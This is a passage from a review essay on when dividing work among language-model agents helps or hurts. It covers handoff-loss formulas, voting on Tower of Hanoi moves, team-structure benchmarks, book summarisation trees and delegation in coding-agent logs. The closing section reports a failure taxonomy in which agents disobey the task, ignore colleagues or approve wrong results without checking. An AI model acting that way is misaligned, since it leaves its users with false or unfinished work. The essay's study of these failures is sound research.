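| Whole question, different roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Whole question, debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Whole question, choose the best answer | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

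These accuracies are averages over the four models and both question sets. A budget of 100 tokens is too small for useful reasoning in any design. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent leads. At 10,000, the designs that repeat the whole question nearly match the single agent, while the two that split the question remain about three to four percentage points behind.

The Gemini models didn't follow their token budgets closely. Under the same nominal limit, a team of Gemini agents produced more visible reasoning than a single agent, which should have favoured the teams. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, debate did beat the single agent on the harder questions, by 47.0% to 41.9%. Asking the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%.

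The reasoning records give some idea of what went wrong. On 1,175 of the harder questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 124 right only as a single agent and 72 right only as a chain of agents. The chain considered about twice as many people, places and other named things. In 23 of the 124 cases, the chain came across the right answer while reasoning but did not give it as its final answer. The single agent did the same in 9 of the 72.

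Tran and Kiela then deliberately damaged the material, using Qwen3-30B with a budget of 1,000 tokens. The single agent was still ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the chain was clearly better at 70%. The chain also came out ahead when they masked 70% of the tokens with a blank symbol. When they deleted tokens instead, the single agent kept a small lead even at the heaviest level, and when they added irrelevant sentences, it led at every level.

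Both designs received the damaged text, so in principle the single agent could have done whatever the chain did. The reversal means the single agent used the text badly. Random corruption is also an artificial way to produce this effect. In ordinary work the record simply gets longer, and we can't predict from Tran and Kiela's results how long it must be before a team does better.

### A gain from free repetition

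Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They proved that a team's relative advantage over one agent grows without limit as the number of steps in a task increases. The advantage also grows with the number of skills each step requires, but only up to a point.

In their model, one agent gets each step right with probability s, so it completes d steps with probability sᵈ. A team has N agents who all attempt the step, and an aggregator that picks the right answer with probability r if at least one of them found it. The team's chance of success is

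[r(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)]ᵈ

(The published definition applies r only once, but Anchan and Sen point out that the proofs apply it at every step.) If s is 90%, a single agent completes 50 steps about 0.5% of the time. Three agents with a perfect aggregator fail a step only if all three miss it, which happens once in 1,000 times, so they complete the task about 95% of the time.

The team succeeds more often because it makes three attempts at each step instead of one, and because its agents fail independently. None of the gain comes from splitting the task, since every agent attempts every step and the formal model includes no summaries and no long context that splitting could avoid. A single language model that answered each step three times, with the same aggregator, would do equally well.

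Both assumptions matter a great deal. If the three agents give one shared answer in a fifth of cases, as in the earlier voting example, success over 50 steps falls from 95% to about 35%, even with a perfect aggregator. If their errors are independent but the aggregator picks the right answer only 90% of the time, the team does slightly worse than one agent. Tang and colleagues justify assuming independence by noting that each agent generates its final answer separately, but the agents in their experiments were copies of one model and had read each other's earlier answers.

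Those experiments used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 900 arithmetic problems and 2,500 short writing tasks. The advantage of debate grew with the number of steps and, less strongly, with the variety of skills. This supports using repeated attempts on long tasks, but the single agent got fewer attempts than the debaters.

### Context degradation against handoff loss

Splitting a task can help if an agent performs worse as its record grows. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off. Short messages spare the next agent a lot of redundant material but may leave out something it needs. Anchan and Sen turned this trade-off into a formula for the length at which splitting becomes the better choice.

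The task is a chain of L steps that must all succeed, and each step adds k tokens to the record. A single agent must attend to the whole record, so its error rate rises as the record grows, an effect called context degradation. In the split system, each new agent starts with a summary of s tokens, so it has less to read, but every handoff causes a loss h.

Anchan and Sen express both effects in the same unit. A step that fails with probability ε has a loss of −ln(1 − ε). For small error rates this is almost the same as ε, so a 2% failure rate is a loss of about 0.02. Because the losses are logarithms, they can be added across successive steps. A task with a total loss of 0.66 succeeds with probability e⁻⁰·⁶⁶, or about 52%.

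Suppose the loss per step rises by λ with every token in the record, and the split system hands over after every step. Each new agent has the task, a summary and one step's material in front of it. By step t, the single agent has t steps' material and no summary, which is k(t − 1) − s more tokens. Its extra loss at that step is λ times this number. From step 2 to step L, the extra losses add up to

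(L − 1)(λkL/2 − λs)

The split system has L − 1 handoffs, with a total loss of (L − 1)h. It therefore wins if

L > 2(h + λs)/(λk)

Anchan and Sen call the first whole number of steps above this value the crossover depth, although it has nothing to do with levels in a hierarchy. Their example is an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction per step. Each transaction adds 400 tokens, a summary takes 300, the loss rises by 0.000005 per token, and each handoff costs 0.02. So λk is 0.002 and λs is 0.0015, which gives

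2(0.02 + 0.0015)/0.002 = 21.5

A single agent does better on ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and handing over after every transaction does better on longer ones. At 22 transactions, each system gets the whole ledger right about 52% of the time. Anchan and Sen chose these numbers to be plausible and did not measure them.

If λ is zero, an agent works equally well however long its record is, so every handoff brings a loss and no benefit. The theorems of Tran and Kiela and of Ao and colleagues apply in this case. Better models should come closer to it, because an agent that handles long records well can do more steps before splitting the task becomes worthwhile.

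The formula also applies to a single agent that clears its context from time to time and continues from its own notes. Such an agent has the same losses as a team, so this benefit of splitting doesn't depend on having a second agent.

### How many steps to give each agent

Handing over after every step is rarely the best way to split. If each agent does m steps, the record grows during its turn and adds about λkm/2 to the average loss per step, while the handoff adds h/m. A larger m increases the first cost and reduces the second. On long tasks their sum is smallest at

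m = √(2h/(λk))

For the ledger this is √(0.04/0.002), or about 4.5. The table uses the same numbers to show how much it matters on a ledger of 100 transactions.

| Transactions per agent | Handoffs | Chance that all 100 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 49 | 11.9% |
| 5 | 19 | 16.2% |
| 10 | 9 | 12.1% |
| 20 | 4 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.002% |

Better-sized pieces also make splitting worthwhile on much shorter ledgers. With four transactions per agent, the split system already does better on a ledger of eight transactions. The crossover at 22 applies only to agents that hand over after every transaction, the case closest to the tiny pieces that factored cognition requires. Pieces that small make sense when handoffs lose almost nothing, as in the million-step puzzle, where each worker received the puzzle's complete state.

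The loss may also stop rising once the record reaches a certain length. Handing over after every step may then never be worthwhile, even though handing over after longer turns is. To decide whether to hand over, a developer has to compare the penalty for a handoff with the total loss that a fresh start avoids over an agent's whole turn.

In the model, a longer summary reduces handoff loss but gives the next agent more to read, so the writer should stop when the attention another token would take up offsets the information it would preserve. The square-root rule assumes that the overhead of a handoff doesn't depend on the length of the next turn. In practice, a note may need to contain more if it has to support twenty steps rather than two.

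### A test on 100 ledgers

Anchan and Sen first measured context degradation on its own. They gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, 100 arithmetic problems twice at each of five context lengths, and filled the space before each problem with irrelevant prose. The share of wrong numbers stayed between 3.5% and 6% from about 100 tokens to 63,000. But the model had also been told at the start to end with a line in a certain format, and the share of answers without that line rose from 0% to 25.5%. At the greatest length, 47 of the 51 answers without the line still had the correct number, so whether a model degrades can depend on what counts as a failure.

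They then tested the whole theory with the same model on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions, using 100 ledgers of each length. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by a code, for example to cancel a deposit from up to twelve steps earlier. The single agent worked through the ledger in one growing conversation. In the split system, each agent processed five transactions and then wrote a note of about 300 tokens with the balance, the open items and the last twelve transactions.

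This time the single agent degraded severely, getting 2.7% of steps wrong when its record was below 2,000 tokens and 71% when it was above 36,000. To estimate handoff loss, Anchan and Sen ran another 100 ledgers for twelve transactions, then ran the next five transactions twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. From these measurements they predicted a crossover at 10 transactions and the success rates in the table.

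| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Split, predicted | Split, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The rates are the share of ledgers on which every scored step was right and, in the split system, every note carried the balance forward correctly. Percentage fees were not scored, because a fee calculated properly on a wrong balance is still wrong. The share of ledgers with the right final balance followed the same pattern, at 49% against 64% for 20 transactions and 0% against 10% for 100.

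The split system won at every length, and every prediction was within nine percentage points of the result. But all three lengths were above the predicted crossover, so the experiment couldn't test the prediction that the single agent wins on shorter ledgers. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of their analysis after all the runs were complete, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if they had made the forecast beforehand.

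Their central estimate of handoff loss was 0.036 per handoff, but it was very imprecise. The 95% interval ran from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data don't establish that the notes lost anything. At the central estimate, the best number of transactions per agent is about 4.8, close to the five they had chosen, but at the upper end of the interval it would be about 11. The predicted crossover could be anywhere between about 6 and 27 transactions.

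The split system's notes also did not count toward its thinking budget. At 20 transactions it wrote about twice as many tokens as the single agent. At 100 the totals were nearly equal, but the single agent had processed ten times as much input because it had to reread its growing record at every step. The experiment is good evidence that fresh contexts can help a weak model with bookkeeping, but for a stronger model the crossover could come at a much higher number of transactions.

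### Three sources of error in a divided document

Anchan and Sen's agents work one after another, whereas the workers in a tree often read different parts of a document at the same time and a manager combines their reports. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, sort the errors of such a system into three types by source. Dependence between chunks causes the loss that would remain even if every worker reported perfectly and the manager combined the reports as well as possible. Faulty combination causes the further loss that occurs when the actual manager combines perfect reports. Confusion within a chunk causes the loss from the workers' own mistakes.

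Each source of error leaves a fraction of the ideal score, and the fractions multiply. If dependence between chunks leaves 90%, combining the workers' answers leaves 95% of that, and the workers' mistakes leave 80% of what remains, the system gets 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 68% of the ideal score. Smaller chunks usually reduce the workers' mistakes but cut more of the connections between parts of the text.

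One task in Xu and colleagues' study was to find a number by its rank in a long list, such as the second smallest. Suppose one worker has 1, 8 and 9, and another has 2, 5 and 7. If each reports the second smallest number in its own chunk, the manager receives 8 and 5, but the right answer is 2. A planning model solved this by asking each worker for its two smallest numbers. Similarly, a manager can calculate an overall average if workers report sums and counts instead of averages. Xu and colleagues treat the planning model's change as a fix for how the results were combined, but the fault was in the workers' instructions, because no manager could have found the answer from 8 and 5.

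Xu and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on six kinds of task with texts of 128,000 tokens. Looking up a value in a list worked about equally well with any chunk size. Splitting helped with finding numbers, summarising and answering questions, and weaker models working on chunks often beat GPT-4o reading the whole text. They explain this by arguing that if a single model's loss grows faster than linearly with the length of the text, while the loss per chunk stays bounded, splitting must do better beyond some length.

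Chunk size also affected the scores. On one set of questions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.63 with chunks of 16,000 tokens and 0.55 with chunks of 2,000. Trying each size on five documents was enough to find the best size, or one almost as good, for all three models tested this way.

Splitting failed on a task that required the models to identify a character whose name was missing from a long script. The clues were in how other characters spoke to and about this person across many scenes, so no worker could pick out the relevant lines from its own chunk alone. Better workers can't make up for this kind of dependence between chunks. The manager would have needed nearly the whole script, so splitting had no advantage over giving it the script at the start.

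## Experiments with language models on divided tasks

Dividing the work into very small pieces works well for the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where a small language model has completed more than a million moves without a mistake. On less orderly tasks, dividing the work has improved results in some experiments and made them much worse in others.

### A million moves without an error

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. When researchers asked leading models of 2025 to write out the whole solution, the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed with more. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports a complete solution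 for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The experiment used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

Each call to the model produced one move. The prompt contained a strategy for solving the puzzle, the position of every disk and the previous move, but no earlier history. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and software copied that position into the next prompt.

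For each move, the software collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. Suppose each answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree. The right answer then wins by a lead of k votes with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, using a single answer per move would produce about 1,000 errors over the whole puzzle. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes gives about a 35% chance of a perfect run, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle needs few extra votes.

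Voting works best on single moves because a vote for a longer sequence counts only if every move in it matches. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, if each move fails 1% of the time, asking for 100 moves per call instead of one roughly doubles the cost of a reliable solution, and asking for 1,000 multiplies it by about 17,000.

The software also discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Such answers were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. Discarding them mattered mainly because they clustered on particular moves, where several votes could go wrong together. When the software tried to repair badly formatted answers instead, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than would be expected if errors were independent.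 Even with discarding, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

Meyerson and colleagues had checked for shared failures beforehand by running the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, and found no move that it got wrong both times. At an error rate near one in 1,000, though, each run would contain only about ten errors, so the check could rule out a large overlap but not a small one.

The experiment shows that a weak model can carry out a known procedure for a very long time, but not that a model can find the procedure, because the researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. They acknowledge that a short computer program can also solve the puzzle. A short message giving the position of the 20 disks contains everything the next worker needs, but a short message can rarely hold everything needed to continue a half-written report or a half-finished proof.

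Giving each worker only the current position also has a drawback. *LEAD* (2026) uses the same isolated steps as a comparison method on Towers of Hanoi and on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of coloured pieces swap places. Discarding the history keeps old mistakes from affecting the model's later moves. But if a wrong position gets through the vote, the next worker has no record that could reveal the mistake.

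Meyerson and colleagues say a central question is whether there are important problems that nobody can divide this finely. They have begun to let models divide the tasks. In a preliminary version, some agents propose ways to split a task into two simpler ones, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats until the pieces are small enough to solve. They describe the results on multiplying large numbers as promising.

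### Gains and losses from the same team

Most tasks have no standard procedure to hand out. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested how a team's structure affects performance on such tasks. They ran 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, with 180 on four benchmarks of 50 to 100 problems each and 80 on two benchmarks of only 20 each. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest was GPT-5.

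The experiments compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, three agents worked separately and software joined their answers without comparing them. In centralised teams, a coordinator assigned work to three agents and checked their results. Decentralised teams debated for three rounds, and hybrid teams had both a coordinator and discussion between agents. The table gives average success rates.

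| Task | One agent | Independent team | Best other team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions for a financial analyst | 35% | 55% | 63% (centralised) |
| Research across many web pages | 32% | 21% | 35% (decentralised) |
| Office work with email and calendars | 63% | 56% | 66% (decentralised) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 44% | 51% (hybrid) |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 35% (hybrid) |

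Centralised teams did 81% better than one agent on the financial questions, while independent teams did 70% worse than one agent at crafting. On a sixth benchmark, which involved operating a computer by typed commands, one agent scored 34%, centralised teams scored 28%, and independent teams scored about the same as one agent.

The financial questions divide naturally because one agent can read news about regulation, another can read the company's official filings and a third can study its operations, with little need to consult each other. In Minecraft, making a wall from diorite rock takes three actions: looking up the recipe, putting six pieces in place and crafting. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting job was necessary, because any agent could look up the recipe immediately and see the inventory.

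The crafting losses therefore come partly from dividing tasks that were too small to divide. A worker in Ought's trees could have answered such a small question directly, but in this experiment the team's structure was fixed before anyone had looked at the task.

Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams, 7.8-fold in decentralised ones, 5.1-fold in hybrid ones and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not of how much more often the teams failed. Across all the benchmarks, single agents failed on 53% of tasks, independent teams on 63% and centralised teams on 54%. Having a coordinator check reports seems to help, but the difference in final answers is far smaller than the difference in error growth.

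The comparison may also have favoured the teams. Kim and colleagues intended to give every system the same number of tokens, but they report that single agents had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as centralised teams, at almost the same success rate. This implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens.

The researchers used these results to build a formula that predicts how well a system will do. On combinations held back for testing, it explained about 37% of the variation in success. A simpler formula, based on the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents, explained 36%, so detailed measurements of how the teams communicated added almost nothing. The full formula correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the held-back combinations. For three newer models, however, it predicted that a hybrid team would do best, but a centralised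 or decentralised team did best each time.

In Garicano's knowledge hierarchy, experts sit at the top and handle the rare problems. Kim and colleagues ran a smaller test that bears on where to put the most capable worker, using centralised teams of one strong and one weak model from the same family. In all three families, the team scored two to five percentage points higher when the weak model coordinated and the strong one did the work. Differences of that size could be due to chance with 100 questions, but they make sense if the coordinator mostly passes on findings that it couldn't have produced itself.

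### Who designs the division

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people chose the team structures, but several research groups have built software that designs teams automatically. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six such frameworks in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*. Some design a new team for every question, while others search for a good design on practice problems. They compared the frameworks with the simple method of asking one model the question five times and taking the most common answer.

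On most combinations of model and benchmark, the simple vote was more accurate, and it often cost less than a tenth as much. With GPT-5 on a web research benchmark, it got 84% right for $67. The most accurate framework got 82% for $126, and another got 72% for $1,370. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics questions, where five of the six frameworks were more accurate than the vote with GPT-5. The best of them scored 38%, compared with 34% for the vote, at about 11 times the cost.

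Jwalapuram and colleagues then examined what the frameworks had built. One framework was supposed to discover complex workflows, but half of its 14 final designs had a model answer the same question three times and then combined the answers. Another gave its agents expert roles, such as physicist or chemist. With GPT-5, these agents agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases, and in a test with GPT-4o, agents that were all called "assistant" did slightly better than the experts. A third framework produced a series of increasingly elaborate designs and had a model choose the best result. The model mostly chose results from early in the list and selected the later designs less than 15% of the time.

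These benchmarks may have contained little that could be divided, so the researchers created a task that clearly could be. Each problem contains tables of share prices over 30 days and a list of trades by two to six investors. The model has to find the dates on which each investor could have bought or sold a certain share to reach a target profit, and then say whose date comes first or last. Each investor's calculation is independent of the others.

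The researchers also designed a division by hand. One agent turns the question into a list of investors and targets. For each investor, a second agent finds the relevant trades and prices, and a third calculates the profit and the price required. An ordinary program passes the results between agents and makes the final comparison.

| Model | Five attempts and a vote | Best automated framework | Division designed by people |
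|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.0% | 63.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o | 22.1% | No clear gain | 22.6% |

With GPT-5, the hand-designed division cost only slightly more than the vote and much less than the best framework. The same division barely helped GPT-4o, which kept making mistakes in finding prices and in arithmetic. Under either method, GPT-4o did no better than naming an investor at random, which would be right about 25% of the time.

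Dividing a task makes each job easier but creates more chances to fail, so the workers need a minimum of competence. A typical problem has about four investors, each requiring two calls to the model. If all eight calls have to be right, workers who are right 99.5% of the time solve 96% of problems, but workers who are right 80% of the time solve only 17%. In practice some errors don't change the winner, but the chance of solving a problem still falls quickly as workers become less reliable.

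The result is weaker evidence about whether a model could have found this division, because the people who designed the division had also written the problems and knew every step of the solution. The same caution applies to the result from Reppert and colleagues, who could see the right answers when they raised accuracy from 38% to 69% on questions about papers on language processing.

It's also unclear how much of GPT-5's gain came from shorter contexts. The paper's statistics put the average problem at about 4,300 tokens, although its description of the hand-designed system mentions more than 50,000. If the first figure is roughly right, GPT-5 could easily have read everything at once. The gain would then have come mainly from making it treat each investor separately and having a program track the results.

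### A team organised like a company

The hand-designed system was built for one kind of problem. In *OrgAgent*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried a general structure borrowed from companies. Three agents, titled chief executive, chief technology and chief operating officer, decide how to approach a question and which skills it needs. A second layer drafts an answer, reviews it and can call in a specialist. A third layer finalizes the answer and checks its format. In the "flat" alternative, agents with the same roles discuss the question as equals.

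On questions that require several linked facts, the hierarchy scored 69 out of 100 with GPT-5 mini, against 50 for the flat team and 51 for a single agent. On long stories that require reasoning, such as murder mysteries, the hierarchy was slightly ahead with GPT-5 mini, but with GPT-OSS-120B the flat team got 69% right and the hierarchy 60%.

The hierarchy consistently used fewer tokens than the flat team, by 46% to 79%. In Leavitt's experiment with groups of students, the wheel also needed fewer messages than the circle. But on the linked-fact questions with GPT-5 mini, the hierarchy used about four times as many tokens as the single agent, which had only one attempt. Jwalapuram and colleagues' results suggest that Wang and colleagues should also have compared the hierarchy with a single agent that votes over several attempts.

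The largest gains came on a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. With GPT-5 mini, the hierarchy scored 63 and the single agent 31. The score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer, and one worker in the hierarchy fits the answer to the benchmark's requirements. Some of this gain may come from better phrasing, or from recognising when to give no answer, rather than from better reading.

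### Summaries of summaries

Summarising a book shows more directly what a hierarchy loses as results pass upward. In 2021 Jeffrey Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a book, then to summarise groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge each step quickly without reading the book, which was the purpose of the method. The final summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books.

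Yapei Chang and colleagues later compared this tree with a chain, in which a model reads a book in order and keeps revising a single summary. In tests on 100 recently published books, the tree produced more coherent summaries, but the chain preserved more detail.

A 2024 project called *FABLES* hired people to check 3,158 claims in summaries that models had produced with a tree. The summaries covered 26 books, and the people checking them had already read the books. Most of the false claims concerned events or the condition of a character, and readers usually had to combine evidence from several parts of the story to detect them. A worker who checks a claim against one chapter would miss many of these errors. The readers also found that summaries left out important events and gave too much weight to the end of the book.

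In late 2025 Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab at MIT introduced recursive language models, which avoid summarising a long text by keeping it outside the model's context, as data in a programming environment. The model writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and call another model on any piece. The code can then count, sort or compare the answers, so the top-level model never has to read them all.

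In one of their tests, the model must find every pair of entries in a long list that meets some condition, which is similar to finding contradictory clauses in a contract. GPT-5 scored less than 0.1% when it read the whole list, as did an agent that repeatedly summarised what it had read, while the recursive version scored 58%.

Much of this gain didn't depend on recursion. A version that could write code but couldn't call other models still scored about 44%. The calls went only one level down, so the experiment provides little evidence about deep trees. As in the share-price problems, ordinary software kept exact records, and models did the parts that required reading.

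### Stronger models and longer contexts

Models still use long texts less well than short ones. Anchan and Sen cite a test in which 11 of 13 models scored less than half as well with 32,000 tokens as with a short text, and even GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. They also cite evidence that a model is more likely to make new errors when its context already contains errors. A worker that sees only the current position of the disks avoids this problem.

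If language models overcome these weaknesses, one reason for dividing tasks disappears, as Anchan and Sen's model predicts. Kim and colleagues found a related pattern across six benchmarks, where teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. This was their most robust statistical result, but with only six benchmarks, the effect of the single agent's score is hard to separate from the effect of the kind of task. Minecraft crafting, for example, had both a high single-agent score and little to divide. A team also has little room to improve on an agent that already succeeds 90% of the time.

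The newest models tested, now about a year old, fit the pattern. On web research, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% with the best team, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. All three models scored about the same with teams, so the model that was strongest alone gained least.

The share-price problems show the opposite pattern. Dividing them in the same way raised GPT-5's score by almost 40 percentage points but did not help GPT-4o. Dividing a task helps only once a model can do each piece reliably, and it helps less once the model can do the whole task alone. As models get better at using long contexts, the gain should shrink for tasks such as reading a set of documents. It should shrink less for tasks that require thousands of exact comparisons, where the advantage comes from a program that counts reliably.

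## Records of agent systems in use

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the tasks and the team structure. Logs of agents doing ordinary research and programming show how often agents divide their work when they don't have to. Several developers have also described what happened when they put many agents on one large project.

### How many findings reach the top

Rong He used such logs to estimate how much of what workers discover reaches the top of a tree. A finding here is one fact, such as the content of a file or the result of a test. Suppose a worker who receives b items keeps each of them with probability

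C × b⁻ᵟ

C is the chance of keeping an item that arrives alone, and δ measures how quickly that chance falls as more items arrive.

If one worker receives all N findings, the expected number in the answer is N × C × N⁻ᵟ, or C × N¹⁻ᵟ. Now take a tree with k levels of workers in which everyone receives b items, so that N = bᵏ. Each finding has to get past k workers, and the expected number in the answer is

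N × (C × b⁻ᵟ)ᵏ = Cᵏ × N¹⁻ᵟ

Each extra level therefore multiplies the result by C, which can't exceed 1. Dividing the work gives every worker less to read, but it subjects each finding to several small losses from crowding, which together equal the single large loss from leaving it undivided.

With the values estimated from the logs, C = 0.571 and δ = 0.34, one worker who receives 100 findings keeps about 12. If ten subordinates receive ten findings each, they keep 26% of them, so their reports contain 26 findings in total. The top worker keeps 26% of those, or about 7. This estimate is high because the model treats the ten reports as ten items. If the top worker had to handle 26 separate findings, it would keep fewer than 5.

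The result also depends on the shape of the curve. If workers kept every item when given ten or fewer, and lost some only when given more, the same tree would deliver all 100 findings. In general, the best span is the largest one at which workers still keep nearly everything.

### Estimating the losses

The estimate of δ comes from 600 logs of a research agent that searches the web and opens some of the pages it finds. For almost 99,000 pages, the logs record how many others the agent had already found and whether it used the page. When the agent had 6 to 12 chances left to open a page, it eventually used 11% of the pages it found after 5 to 15 others, but only 3% of those it found after more than 250. Over all such comparisons, δ was 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.38.

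C comes from 16,082 steps in which the agent ran a search and then wrote its next message. In 550 of these steps, the search returned a single result, and the agent mentioned that result in 57.1% of them.

To estimate how often briefings go wrong, He used 1,012 logs of agent teams from a collection that Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. Misunderstandings between agents were more common in runs with more handoffs, and the size of the increase suggests that about one briefing in sixteen goes wrong. At that rate, a run with 17 handoffs, the median for one of the systems, would have a 66% chance of at least one misunderstanding, and 60% of that system's runs had one. But this system supplied almost all the evidence, since the number of handoffs hardly varied in most of the others. Runs that are already failing also tend to produce extra handoffs, so the true rate may be lower.

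Together, the two losses mean that a second level loses 46% of the findings. C is the weakest part of this figure, because some of the search results that the agent ignored must have been useless, and a subordinate should leave useless pages out of a report. If workers passed on 95% of the useful findings, a second level would lose about 11%, including the briefing errors. But a search result that the agent ignores at first stays in its context and may help later, whereas a manager has to go back to the source to use anything a report leaves out.

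It's also doubtful that one kind of step can represent every level, since a subordinate's report is different in kind from a search result. Even within the search logs, the agent mentioned about a third of the results whether there were 5 or 41, while the effect of crowding appeared only over the whole session, so a single curve doesn't describe both patterns.

Finally, the model assumes that findings survive independently, although a real summary may omit a whole subject and all its findings together. Losing findings together doesn't change the average number that survive, but it matters when findings are useful only in combination. When two findings each have a 7% chance of reaching the top, both arrive about 0.5% of the time if they survive independently, and 7% of the time if they always survive or disappear together.

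### What an extra level can gain

Fewer errors may reach the top worker. A subordinate's context disappears when its job ends, but the top worker's lasts for the whole task, and it is hard to remove anything from it. The top worker receives N¹ᐟᵏ items. If each has a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that none is wrong is (1 − ε) to the power N¹ᐟᵏ. The table uses 100 findings, ε = 2% and the estimated losses, including briefing errors.

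| Levels of workers | Findings in the answer | Chance that no error reaches the top worker | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 13% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 82% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 91% | 3.1 |

Two levels are best by the combined measure in the last column. The best number of levels rises slowly with task size, to three for 10,000 findings and four for a million.

This calculation assumes that a report based on ten findings is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. If subordinates passed on every error they received, the top worker of a two-level tree would have the same 13% chance of avoiding errors as a lone worker. If their reports left out errors at the same rate as true findings, the chance would be about 59%. The measure also treats one error as a total failure, which is too harsh for most research. Delegation would score better in nearly every real coding session if the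 error rate were set to the rate at which tools returned errors in those sessions, about 4.6%.

The other gain is lower cost. An agent working alone rereads its growing record at every step. In 6,567 coding sessions, doubling the number of steps multiplied the tokens read by about 2.6. The multiple would have been four if the agents hadn't periodically compressed their records. Subordinates with short records cost less to run, so the same money pays for more searching. By He's estimate, two levels deliver more findings than one for the same money once a task involves more than about 400 findings.

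Splitting the work leads to losses in this model because the measure is how many findings survive. In the ledger experiment, a run was successful only if every step was right, and splitting helped a small model at every length tested. Splitting also does better in the theoretical model when the measure is the chance that no error reaches the top. Late in a 100-transaction ledger, a note that lists the balance, the open items and the last twelve transactions has dropped more than 80 others. That is a heavy loss as a count of findings, but the next agent doesn't need the missing transactions. A review of medical research, however, gets worse with every relevant trial it omits, while one small mistake may do little harm.

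### How often coding agents delegate

Few coding sessions are large enough for delegation to save money. In the median session, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, received 22 tool results, such as the output of a command, and OpenAI's Codex received 40. The agents delegated work in 563 (7.8%) of 7,244 sessions. They usually started only one subordinate at a time, and no subordinate delegated further.

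Agents mostly delegated early or not at all. To find out whether a full context prompts delegation, He looked at every step up to each agent's first delegation. Among agents that had taken the same number of steps, having twice as much material in context lowered the odds of delegating by about 3%. Counting whole sessions would have given the wrong answer, because subordinates' work appears in the same log and makes sessions with delegation look larger.

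This doesn't prove that agents ignore a filling context, because the long sessions without delegation may mostly have been unsuited to it. Among medium-sized sessions, agents delegated in 20.7% of those where they compressed their records and 8.7% of those where they didn't, but these figures don't show whether compression or delegation came first.

The cost estimates imply that delegation would be worthwhile in between 0.7% and 11.3% of sessions. The actual share of sessions with delegation falls within this range, but the range is so wide that this is a weak test. Even if the overall amount of delegation is right, an agent that decides at the start does so before the task's length is known, so it may delegate in the wrong sessions.

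### How agent teams fail

Cemri and colleagues created their collection to find out why teams of language models fail. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) sorts the failures into 14 types and three broad categories. The table shows shares of all failures, taken from *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), and shares of runs affected in the full collection of 1,642 logs.

| Category | Examples | Share of failures | Share of runs affected |
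|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task, not knowing when to stop | 42% | 58% |
| Misalignment between agents | Drifting off the task, ignoring a colleague, failing to ask for clarification | 37% | 53% |
| Verification | Failing to check a result, approving a wrong one | 21% | 55% |

Many runs had failures in more than one category, and about a quarter had none. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not prevent these failures, because even capable individuals fail in a badly designed organisation.

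The counts support this only in part. A model working alone can also disobey its instructions or approve its own mistakes, so we would need a comparison with single agents to know how many failures come from having a team. But most of the failures under misalignment are close to what the economics of hierarchies predicts. A worker who doesn't ask for clarification has an incomplete briefing and may not know it, like the worker who checked only whether the two tablets in the iron trial looked alike.

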